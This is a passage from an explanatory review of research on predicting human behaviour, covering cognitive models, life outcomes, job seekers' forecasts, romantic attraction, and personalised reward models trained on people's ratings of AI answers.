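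Oh and Gobet repeated such tests on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Without the instructions, the models lost only 16% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers also replaced details such as "a small white triangle" with "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. This suggests that such models do use what participants saw and were told during the task. But the altered prompts were unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the loss.

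Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) call it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model works as people do. Orr and colleagues note that Binz and colleagues originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned down this claim on publication. The published paper presents a unified theory as the next step.

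A model can predict behaviour without working like a mind, but some differences between the two lead to wrong predictions. According to a news report in Science (2025), critics pointed out that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Its predictions of how many digits a person would remember would then be too high.

### Later work on Centaur's approach

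Oh and Gobet found that Centaur's size contributed little to its accuracy on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. On 18 new experiments, larger models were clearly better, but training on Psych-101 helped much less than it had on familiar ones. Only three of their 14 trained models were more accurate than the best model without this training. Centaur's approach therefore works best when researchers already have many other people's choices from the same experiment.

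*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), also led by Binz, introduces Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times larger than Psych-101. It finds that post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a useful assistant, makes the model worse at predicting people's choices. Most of the digital twins described earlier used post-trained models, which may have made their predictions less accurate.

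Neither dataset follows the same person from one experiment to another, so researchers cannot use them to test whether someone's choices between gambles, for example, help predict how that person will behave in a memory test or an economic game. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that Psych-101 lacks information about individual differences, and would like to add participants' age, personality and social background. Centaur can learn someone's habits during an experiment but has no other information about that person.

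### The Fragile Families Challenge

Choices in laboratory tasks are easier to predict because the model sees everything the experimenter shows the participant, and the participant makes the next choice within seconds. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested predictions over a much longer period.

They used a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Most of its results were already available to researchers. For 4,242 families, the data included 12,942 variables from the child's birth to age nine, drawn from interviews with parents, teachers and children, tests of the children's abilities, and home visits.

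The researchers invited teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, its material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams trained their models on the outcomes for half of the families. The researchers withheld the outcomes for the other half and used some of them for the final test. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

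The measure of success was the share of variation explained:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average every time. The best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is only 10% smaller than when predicting the average at an R² of 0.19, and less than 3% smaller at 0.05.

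Salganik and colleagues compared these results with a simple regression that used only four variables. Three described the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, education and marital status. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The best models were only slightly more accurate than this regression, and many submissions were less accurate.

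Poor methods alone are unlikely to explain the errors, because the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to go wrong on the same families. For eviction, job loss and job training, the largest errors were for the families where the event happened, who are often the ones a government would most want to identify.

The challenge compared models with a regression, not with the families' own forecasts. It therefore shows that these outcomes were hard to predict from this dataset, but not whether a parent could have predicted them better.

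### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They focused on grades and divided the prediction error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. Suppose a dataset records only whether a child's parents are married, and children with married parents have an average grade of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of these children have much higher or lower grades, and no model could tell them apart using this dataset. Learning error comes from getting the group's average wrong. If a model predicts 2.8 for these children, its learning error is 0.2², or 0.04.

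The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. One was events that happened after the researchers had collected the data. A girl the paper calls Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Some events were much smaller. Charles, who went to school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75 that term, while the best model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother stopped him from working there.

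Prediction errors also came from facts that the study had never recorded. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

The third was imprecise measurement. At nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and her mother calling the police. The model could not distinguish her from children with a much milder problem. It predicted an average of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

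These stories are plausible, but the researchers collected them after the fact and chose many of the children because the model had predicted their grades badly. Other children lose a parent and keep their grades up. Knowing about Bella's father would have improved the predictions only if such deaths usually affect grades.

Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of facts about each child. Recording more facts would reduce it but could increase learning error, because fewer children would share the same combination of facts. Even if experts picked the 1,000 most useful variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate about 500,000 effects, and the challenge provided grades for only 2,121 children to learn from.

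Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, or when someone's past result is a good guide to the next. Many everyday choices meet one or both of these conditions, so models may be good at predicting what someone buys tomorrow even though they are poor at predicting a child's grades six years ahead.

The interviews also suggest that people's own forecasts could help when people know something relevant that is not in the data. Lola and Hennessey did, although a nine-year-old might not have known how much it would matter. But Bella could not have predicted her father's death any better than the model could.

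### Job seekers' own forecasts

Whether someone will find work is also hard to predict from records. Kuikka's *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment* used Finnish population registers and found that models were accurate overall mainly because they were right about people who had jobs. They misclassified most unemployed people.

van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Re-Employment*, compared a model with people's forecasts of their own outcome. They asked 1,158 newly unemployed Germans for the percentage chance that they would find a job in the next six months. The workers' caseworkers at the employment agency had also recorded whether they expected them to find a job within six months.

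The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. The researchers trained it on the records of people who had become unemployed a year earlier, which included their education and up to seven years of work history. For the main comparison, they treated any forecast above 50% as a prediction that the person would find a job. About 53% of the workers found a job.

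| Forecaster | Share predicted to find a job | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for everyone | 100% | 53% | 0 |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% | 0.036 |
| Workers | Almost 80% | 63.0% | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% | 0.084 |

The random forest was the most accurate of the three forecasters, but none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When each forecast used its best cut-off instead of 50%, the forest's lead over the workers shrank to less than a percentage point (65.5% against 64.8%). The workers were at least as accurate as the forest among women, younger people, and those with a general rather than a vocational education.

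The caseworkers' predictions had almost no bias but were the least accurate. The job seekers were much too optimistic, and nearly half of them said they were certain to find a job. Yet their forecasts separated those who would find work from those who would not almost as well as the forest did. To correct for their optimism, only forecasts of at least 87% were counted as predictions of finding work, but this raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points.

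The workers may have had an advantage over the caseworkers because they gave their forecasts four to six weeks after losing their jobs. By then, some would have known how their first applications were going. The caseworkers usually made their assessments earlier, often after a single meeting.

Together, the forecasts explained more of the variation in outcomes than any one of them did. Adding the workers' forecasts to the forest's raised R² from 0.084 to 0.130, and adding the caseworkers' raised it to 0.140. A rule that predicted a job only when the forest and the worker both predicted one was right 66.2% of the time. The researchers derived and tested this rule on the same people, so it might do slightly worse with others.

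The gain from combining them means that the workers knew things that were not in their records. The forest's predictions hardly improved even when the researchers gave it monthly work histories going back as far as 25 years.

MovieLens members' forecasts likewise improved the best algorithm's predictions of their film ratings. Van den Berg and colleagues also cite research in which people's expectations helped predict their later earnings, whether they would lose their jobs and how long they would live. Those studies mostly used regressions with fairly few other facts about each person, so a model with better data might already include some of the information in people's forecasts.

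Van den Berg and colleagues recommend that employment agencies routinely ask job seekers for their own forecasts and train future models on the answers. They advise against having caseworkers ask the question, because job seekers might then say what they think the agency wants to hear.

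## Romantic attraction and relationship satisfaction

In the German study of job seekers, a random forest predicted who would find work about as well as the job seekers themselves did. The same method could not predict which two people would be especially attracted to each other. Many dating services claim to make this prediction from questionnaires that users fill in before meeting anyone.

### General appeal and unique attraction

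*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) studied two groups of undergraduates, 163 in 2005 and 187 in 2007. The students filled in a 30-minute questionnaire covering more than 100 traits and preferences, including their personality, their values, how attractive they thought they were and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each had four-minute speed dates with about 12 students of the opposite sex. After each date, they rated how much they liked the person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes to them.

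The researchers averaged these three ratings and divided the result into parts:

rating = overall average + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect

The actor effect is how much the rater likes their dates in general, and the partner effect is how much dates in general like the person being rated. The relationship effect is whatever remains, which is one person's unique attraction to another. Suppose the overall average is 5 out of 9, Nadia gives her dates 6 on average, and Marcus receives 6.5 on average. We would expect Nadia to give Marcus 5 + 1 + 1.5, or 7.5. Her unique attraction to him is 1.5 points if she gives him 9, and −1.5 if she gives him 6, even though 6 is above the overall average.

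Chen and colleagues divided film ratings in much the same way. Researchers call the variation in the three effects actor, partner and relationship variance. The table shows how much each contributed to the students' ratings and how much of each the models could predict from the questionnaires.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation in ratings | How much of it the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
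| Actor variance | 12–14% | 4–18% |
| Partner variance | 23–26% | 7–27% |
| Relationship variance | 31–36% | None |
| Noise | 27–32% | Not tested |

The random forests predicted unique attraction from both people's answers to every question, so they could detect a pattern such as anxious men preferring calm women without the researchers having to suggest it. But the models explained between −5% and 1% of the variance in unique attraction. A negative figure means that predicting the same value for every pair would have been more accurate.

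Joel and colleagues also trained models on the first group and tested them on the second. The predictions correlated at 0.19 with how much people liked their dates in general and at 0.26 with how much their dates liked them. The correlations with unique attraction were −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

Unique attraction was measurable, not just noise in the ratings. When the researchers gave the models the students' other impressions of each date, such as how much chemistry they had felt, the models explained 16% to 29% of relationship variance. However, this result does not show what caused unique attraction, because the students recorded these impressions at the same time as their attraction, and feeling chemistry with someone is almost the same as being attracted to them.

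### Simulated speed dates

If attraction depends on how a conversation goes, a model might do better by simulating the conversation. Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) tried this in *Love First, Know Later*, using data on 8,378 real speed dates from 2002 to 2004. A language model turned each participant's profile, which included their interests and self-rated attractiveness and intelligence, into a description of 300 to 500 words. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, played both people on the date. A language model then read the conversation and rated how compatible the two people were.

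The researchers tested whether these ratings could predict matches, in which both people said yes to each other. They measured AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen match a higher score than a randomly chosen pair who did not match. Guessing scores 0.50. The observer scored 0.60, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that used no simulation, scored 0.61. On F1, which combines the share of predicted matches that were real with the share of real matches that were predicted, the observer scored 0.67 and the regression 0.66. Shang and colleagues say that their method beat the alternatives, but its scores on these measures were not meaningfully different from the regression's.

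Neither score is evidence that the simulation predicted unique attraction, because popular people get more matches whoever they meet. Suppose half the participants get a yes on 70% of their dates and the other half on 30%, and nobody is uniquely attracted to anyone. Two popular people would match 49% of the time and two unpopular people 9% of the time. A predictor given only each person's popularity would have an AUC of 0.70, well above what the simulation achieved. To test for unique attraction, the researchers would have to subtract each person's actor and partner effects from the ratings, as Joel and colleagues did, and predict what remains.

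Shang and colleagues also prove that their predictions would become accurate if the simulated people behaved almost exactly like the real ones. Their proof assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship turns out and that people respond consistently in them. They do not show that a short profile contains enough information to imitate someone that closely. Mistral-Nemo is much weaker than current models, but a better model would still have to guess whatever the profile left out.

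### Interest over several months

Four minutes may be too short for compatibility to emerge. *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2023) followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. Every three weeks, the students named the two people they were most interested in and rated their interest in everyone they had named so far. They named 1,065 potential partners and eventually dated 11% of them.

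The students had answered questions about 159 of their own traits and preferences at the start. When they first named a potential partner, they also made 30 judgments about that person, such as how exciting the person was and whether the interest seemed mutual. Averaged over several versions of the analysis, these judgments explained about 31% of the variation in a student's first and highest ratings of interest. The students' own traits explained about 7%, and no more than about 3% in the strictest tests. Adding the traits to the judgments improved the predictions by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

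But the students made the judgments at the same time as their first ratings, so the 31% mostly describes how well two current opinions agree. The same judgments explained less than 8% of the variation in the students' last ratings of those people. A model could predict that a new crush would weaken, since interest typically fell by almost a full point on a 7-point scale within three weeks. But the models could not predict whose interest would grow or fade, and explained at most 2.4% of the differences in how it changed.

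### Satisfaction in established couples

Couples who have been together for years know far more about each other. In *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) combined 43 studies that followed a total of 11,196 couples for 14 months on average. They again used random forests, this time to predict how satisfied each person was with the relationship.

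| Information given to the model | Variation in current satisfaction explained |
|---|---|
| The person's own judgments of the relationship | 45% |
| The partner's judgments of the relationship | 15% |
| Both people's judgments | 46% |
| The person's own traits | 19% |
| The partner's traits | 5% |
| Both people's traits | 21% |
| Everything | 44% |

The most useful judgments included how committed the partner seemed, how much the person appreciated the partner, and how often the couple fought. Once a model had one person's judgments, the other person's answers added almost nothing. In a news release from Western University (2020), Samantha Joel said she was surprised that the partner's traits explained only 5%. She added that the choice of partner could still matter, because partners help shape things like conflict and intimacy.

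The models did much worse at predicting satisfaction at the end of the studies, where people's judgments explained at most 18% of the variation and traits at most 12%. The models explained no more than 5% of the variation in how satisfaction changed. Noise may account for some of their failure to predict change, because a change score contains the noise from more than one rating. If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.85 and their correlation is 0.70, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 0.5. Even a perfect predictor of real change could then explain only half the variation in the scores, but that is still far more than the 5% the models explained at most.

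*Machine learning meets partner matching* (Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe, 2019) reported much better long-term predictions. Among 192 Germans, personality questionnaires explained 37% of the variation in relationship quality four years later. As in the larger study, adding information about the partner or the couple's similarity did not improve the predictions. Most participants were already in the relationship when they answered, and many questions asked about their experiences in love. Someone in an unhappy marriage may report more doubt and disappointment, so the questionnaires probably measured the relationship as well as the person's character. The result therefore does not show that a dating service could predict how happy two strangers would be together.

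A similar problem affects the 45% in the larger study. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,439 Americans to test whether common relationship questionnaires measure different things. In the first of two surveys, 2,000 people rated 206 statements on 27 supposedly separate topics, such as trust, communication and sex. A single general factor, which the researchers interpret as how people feel about the relationship overall, accounted for 45% of the variation in the answers. Adding two more factors raised this to only 59%, and the first of those mainly separated positively worded statements from negatively worded ones.

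Kim and colleagues connect this to an effect called sentiment override, in which people answer specific questions based on their overall feeling about the relationship. Someone who is happy in their relationship but can't remember how often their partner hugged them last week may assume it was often. If people also use that feeling to rate their satisfaction, a model that predicts satisfaction from their other answers is partly predicting it from the same feeling.

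Joel and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out answers about trust, intimacy, love and passion. When they also left out eight other topics, including appreciation and conflict, the models explained less. So the 45% is not good evidence that a computer can discover how happy people are in their relationships, because they have already largely reported this in their answers. The language models that rated people's personalities from their video diaries had the same advantage.

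### Why unique attraction is hard to predict

The speed-dating study may have been too small. In the first group, the models had 181 facts about each man and 181 about each woman, which gives 32,761 ways to combine one of his with one of hers, but data on only 958 dates. Joel and colleagues tested whether random forests could find such combinations by creating artificial data in which certain preferences and traits did produce attraction. The models found these effects about as well as a regression in which the relevant preferences and traits were specified in advance. They would therefore probably have found a few strong rules about who suits whom in the real data, but they might have missed thousands of weak ones. Finding those could take many thousands of participants, as many as the Facebook personality model needed to learn from people's likes.

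The questionnaires may also have asked about the wrong things. They could not record a person's voice or way of listening, and Eastwick and colleagues suggest testing actual behaviour, such as whether agreeable people are drawn to those who give compliments. People's descriptions of themselves can also be wrong. If a man wrongly believes he is funny, a model will overestimate his appeal to women who like funny men. But the self-reports had some value, since they predicted who would be popular.

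Some researchers have observed couples instead of asking them about their traits. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, studied the emotions of 101 couples during a positive conversation and a negative one. Emotional patterns in the positive conversation predicted which couples would separate within two years, but those in the negative conversation did not. Only 17 couples separated, so the result may not hold for other couples.

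Eastwick and colleagues favour another explanation, that much of compatibility develops within the relationship. Two people may become close because one supported the other at a difficult moment, or because they enjoy teasing each other in a way that neither does with anyone else. A questionnaire completed before they met could not record this. The explanation seems more convincing for relationships that develop over months than for a four-minute date, although a joke that goes down well could make a difference even then.

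The evidence so far does not show which of these explanations is right. It counts against simple rules that strongly predict who will be attracted to whom among students of similar age and education. Some matches would probably be easy to predict in a more varied group, because most 20-year-olds would rather date another 20-year-old than someone of 40. The speed-dating models also had no record of whom each student had liked before. Film recommenders rely on this kind of information, and the speed-dating models might have done better with it.

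### What people can foresee about their own attraction

People can predict some things about their own dating. Students who expected to be choosy tended to like fewer of their dates, and those who considered themselves attractive were more popular. But these predictions concern how much a student likes dates in general (the actor effect) and how much dates generally like the student (the partner effect), not whom a particular student will like.

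A person's description of their ideal partner is the closest thing to a forecast of unique attraction. Eastwick and colleagues asked the students how much they wanted a partner to have each of 14 traits, such as being ambitious, patient or attractive. If stated ideals are accurate, a potential partner's ambition should matter more to students who said they wanted an ambitious partner. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind on the students' initial interest for any of the 14 traits.

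The researchers also compared how much each student said they valued a trait with the preference revealed by whom they were actually interested in. The average correlation was only 0.02. Earlier studies had found a correlation of about 0.20 when people rated photographs, so stated ideals may predict reactions to a dating profile better than reactions to someone in person. Men rated looks as more important than women did, but a potential partner's attractiveness predicted both sexes' interest about equally well.

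Previous research had found that people tend to have partners with the traits they say they want, which seems to contradict these results. Eastwick and colleagues found the same pattern among their students, with an average correlation of 0.21, even though students did not find people more appealing for matching their ideals. One possible reason is that people who value a trait tend to see it in everyone they know. The study did not cover wealth or status, for which there is some evidence that stated ideals predict attraction.

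None of these studies asked people to predict how attracted they would be to a particular person they had not met, so the studies do not show whether a model could predict this better than people themselves. In Gilbert's experiment, a stranger's report of a speed date helped people predict their own enjoyment, but they may mainly have learned from it how likeable the other person was in general.

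For the 14 traits in Eastwick's study, an assistant that ranked potential partners by its user's stated ideals would probably do no better than one that used another student's ideals. This may not apply to practical requirements such as wanting children, which can strongly affect whether two people stay together even if they have no effect on a first date.

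## Reward models that predict one person's ratings of AI answers

The speed-dating models could partly predict how popular a student would be, but not which two students would be especially attracted to each other. AI developers similarly want to predict which of their assistants' answers people will like in general, and which ones a particular user will like. Unlike the dating researchers, they can use records of what each user has liked before.

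### How a reward model works

Developers train most assistants partly on human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

Reward models usually turn scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

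P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Researchers then test the model on new pairs and count it as right when the preferred answer has the higher score, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

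A reward model that gives each answer the same score for everyone predicts poorly when people disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 users always prefer a detailed answer to a short one, and the other 40 always prefer the short one. The best-fitting scores for the two answers differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which gives every user a 60% chance of preferring the detailed answer. The model therefore predicts that everyone will prefer the detailed answer, and is right about only 60 of them. Personalisation could raise its accuracy to 100%. But as with choices between gambles, the same scores would also fit 100 users who each chose the detailed answer 60% of the time, and personalisation could not improve the predictions for them.

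Averaging can also produce a result that nobody wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated users who wanted an agent to go to different places in a maze. When the researchers trained the agent on a single score for everyone, it went to a place that suited none of the users.

### Ways to personalise the score

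Poddar and colleagues' own method, variational preference learning, represents each user's tastes as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It works in three steps:

1. A neural network called the encoder reads a few comparisons the user has made and estimates the user's vector. A few comparisons leave some doubt, so the encoder produces a range of plausible vectors.
2. A second network takes a vector from that range, along with a new answer, and gives the answer a score. The same answer can score 3 for one user and −1 for another.
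3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a prediction.

The researchers train both networks together on many users' comparisons, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that help predict each user's other choices. They suggest that a new user could answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey. In simulated robot tasks, the method performed equally well with half as many questions when it picked the most informative ones.

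*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. Its model gives each answer several scores instead of one and combines them using each user's own weights. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 2 points on the first score and loses by 1 point on the second. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A leads by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 points overall, which gives an 80% chance that the user prefers A. For a user with the weights swapped, A trails by 0.4 points and the chance is 40%.

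The model learns the shared scores from everyone's comparisons, without anyone specifying what the scores should represent. This resembles the matrix factorisation used in film recommenders, but the model computes the scores from an answer's text, so it can handle answers that nobody has rated. For each new user, the researchers estimated only a set of weights, using between about four and 50 comparisons, depending on the dataset.

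*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that describes the user in words. A language model reads some of the user's past comparisons, guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess and keeps the set that best predicts other choices by the same user. The language model then turns these explanations into a written profile. The final prompt combines the profile with the most informative of the user's past choices. Most users in the study had five to 15 comparisons for the method to learn from.

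A written profile can oversimplify a person's preferences, since someone may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. In *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model therefore writes a new profile and scoring criteria for each situation. It can also average several of these assessments and add scores based on the preferences of similar users, much as collaborative filtering does.

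### Results on simulated users

Personalisation looks very effective in tests on simulated users. Poddar and colleagues created one user who always preferred the more helpful answer and another who always preferred the more honest one, and left out pairs on which the two agreed. A general reward model was right 50% of the time, compared with 75% for variational preference learning, a personalised method. With four simulated users, the figures were 53% and 61%.

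These results may not be robust. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested variational preference learning with different language models and found about 50% accuracy with two simulated users and 58% to 59% with four.

Bose and colleagues simulated 2,000 users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. When the users' tastes differed most, LoRe was 93.8% accurate, compared with 86.4% for a general model. But LoRe assumes that each person's taste is a weighted mixture of shared scores. The researchers built the simulated users that way, and real people may not fit the assumption as well.

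*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick an answer that follows a user's own criteria over one that violates them. Even the best model was less than 76% accurate in every subject area. The users did not choose between the answers themselves, so the benchmark measures how well a model applies someone's criteria, which may not match how that person would choose.

### Results on real people

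Much of the evidence on real individuals comes from the PRISM dataset, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described what they wanted from an AI and then held about six conversations each. For each opening question, they rated answers from up to four of the study's 21 language models. Researchers can link every rating to the person who gave it and turn any two ratings of answers to the same question into a comparison.

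Ryan and colleagues combined part of PRISM with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They chose users and questions for which personalisation was likely to help, and kept only pairs of answers on which five language models disagreed. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment. The users tested from Community Alignment had typically made 225 comparisons each.

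| Study | People tested | General model | Personalised model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 1,286 | 62.5% | 71.0% | 8.5 |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 40 | 63.7% | 66.5% | 2.8 |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 89 | 71.5% | 72.2% | 0.7 |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 378 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 0.5 |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 | 67.0% | 67.0% | Less than 0.1 |
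| Eldagla and colleagues, PRISM | 1,029 | 63.3% | About the same | No reliable gain |

The largest gain in the table, LoRe's, is unreliable because of a bug. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted preferred answers as ordinary text but put brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so a model could identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it started from. After corresponding with the LoRe team, they concluded that the bug had also affected the published figures.

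They did not check the results on Reddit data, in which 40 paid workers had compared summaries of posts. LoRe's lead there was 5.6 points when Bose and colleagues trained the models on 100 comparisons from each of 20 workers. With 150 comparisons each, the lead fell to 2.8 points because the extra data helped the general model more than the personalised one.

Written profiles raised accuracy by less than a point, which is well within the margin of error, and in some versions they reduced it. Profiles and past choices helped more when Ryan and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the judge, without training it on other people's comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, the profiles and choices raised the judge's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%, and each additional comparison from a user added about 0.8 points. The general reward model, trained on thousands of comparisons, was still almost ten points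 more accurate.

Even the judge's improvement may not come from learning what is distinctive about each user, because a user's past choices can also teach an untrained judge what most people like, such as longer answers. Eldagla and colleagues checked for this problem in their own reward model, which adds a personal adjustment to weights that everyone shares, by predicting each user's choices with a version fitted to someone else. On both datasets, a user's own version predicted that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's version did.

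The personal adjustments did not help even the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons each. They also did not help 60 people the model had not trained on. Accuracy for this group was 66.6% with the shared weights alone, 65.4% after the model adjusted to five of their comparisons, and 66.1% after 50.

To test whether the method could detect individual tastes, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. The model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so it can detect strong differences with as much data as PRISM users provided. It might still miss weaker differences, or tastes that its representation of the answers does not capture.

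Some individual differences seem to be real. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants and found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length. But most participants had only about six conversations, too few to estimate these differences well. Personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model improved them by 1.11 points.

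PRISM may also understate what personalisation could achieve. The researchers told the language models to keep their answers under 50 words, which left less room for differences in length and detail. And a general model can infer some of a user's tastes from the question alone. For example, someone who asks for a bedtime story probably wants a different style from someone who asks about tax law.

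Zhang and colleagues report the best results so far on widely used personalised benchmarks, improving on earlier methods by an average of 2.31%. Averaging several assessments and using similar users' preferences added about 3%. Some of that gain could come from removing noise, as it did when Goldberg averaged the psychologists' ratings, so it is not clear evidence that the model captured more about each user.

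### Tests in which users judge new answers

The studies so far predict choices that people had already made. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to try models trained on the original ratings. One model was trained on everyone's ratings together, and another also learned a vector for each participant. Participants also tried the original model without this training, and a version with a written description of the participant in its prompt. They did not know which model was which.

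Participants chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on everyone's ratings, 22.0% for the original model and 17.7% for the one with a written description. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general liked.

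Knowing more about a user can make an answer worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair used stored information about them. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9% of the time. When the model was told to use personal information whenever it could, they preferred the personalized answer 34.6% of the time and the other 49.3% of the time.

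The same study trained a reward model on features of the answers, such as whether they made unwarranted assumptions about the user. It predicted new people's choices with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as a judge. It needed no ratings from a new user, because it gave each feature the same weight for everyone. The model could use facts about someone's life, but it had learned only how people in general want an assistant to use them.

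### How often people agree with themselves and with each other

An accuracy of 65% or 70% may be close to the best possible if people are inconsistent. Ten participants in the memory study judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. Someone who first preferred one answer and later rated the two about the same counted as inconsistent.

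As in the canteen example, a predictor that knew each person's more likely choice could do better than this, reaching up to 80% accuracy. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is more than 10 points in either direction, so these figures are rough.

The memory study tested its reward model only on pairs for which people had a strong preference. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly, while people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences. For these pairs, a model that applied the same weights to everyone therefore predicted a user's choice about as well as the user's own earlier choice would have.

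Kirk and colleagues measured consistency within a single session by comparing how participants ranked the four models with how they rated them. The rankings and ratings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, and the correlation between them implies that they agreed on the order of about 79% of pairs, ignoring ties. The researchers also gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the same conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and put about 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant.

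Agreement between different people varies with the task and with how researchers count ties. In *TaP* (2025), people who compared 300 pairs of AI answers agreed almost 80% of the time. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts 10% of the time. In the remaining 46% of cases, one person had a preference and the other called it a tie. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found only moderate agreement between trained raters of personalised answers, and its reward models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3.

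The pairs, instructions and raters all differed between these studies, and some pairs are much easier to judge than others, so the figures don't show that people agree with others more than with themselves. To find out how much personalisation could add, researchers would need to measure both kinds of agreement on the same pairs, and none of these studies measured both. Personalisation could add a lot if people repeated 80% of their own choices but agreed with others on only 65%, and very little if both figures were 80%.

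### Users' own descriptions of what they want

A developer could also ask users what kind of answers they like. People seem to stand by what they say. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences.

But the descriptions are of limited use for predicting ratings. PRISM participants had rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as creativity and factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that people who gave a quality priority tended to favour answers from models that other participants considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measurable features of the text meant to represent it. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of 60 readers whose stated tastes helped little in modelling their choices between pieces of creative writing.

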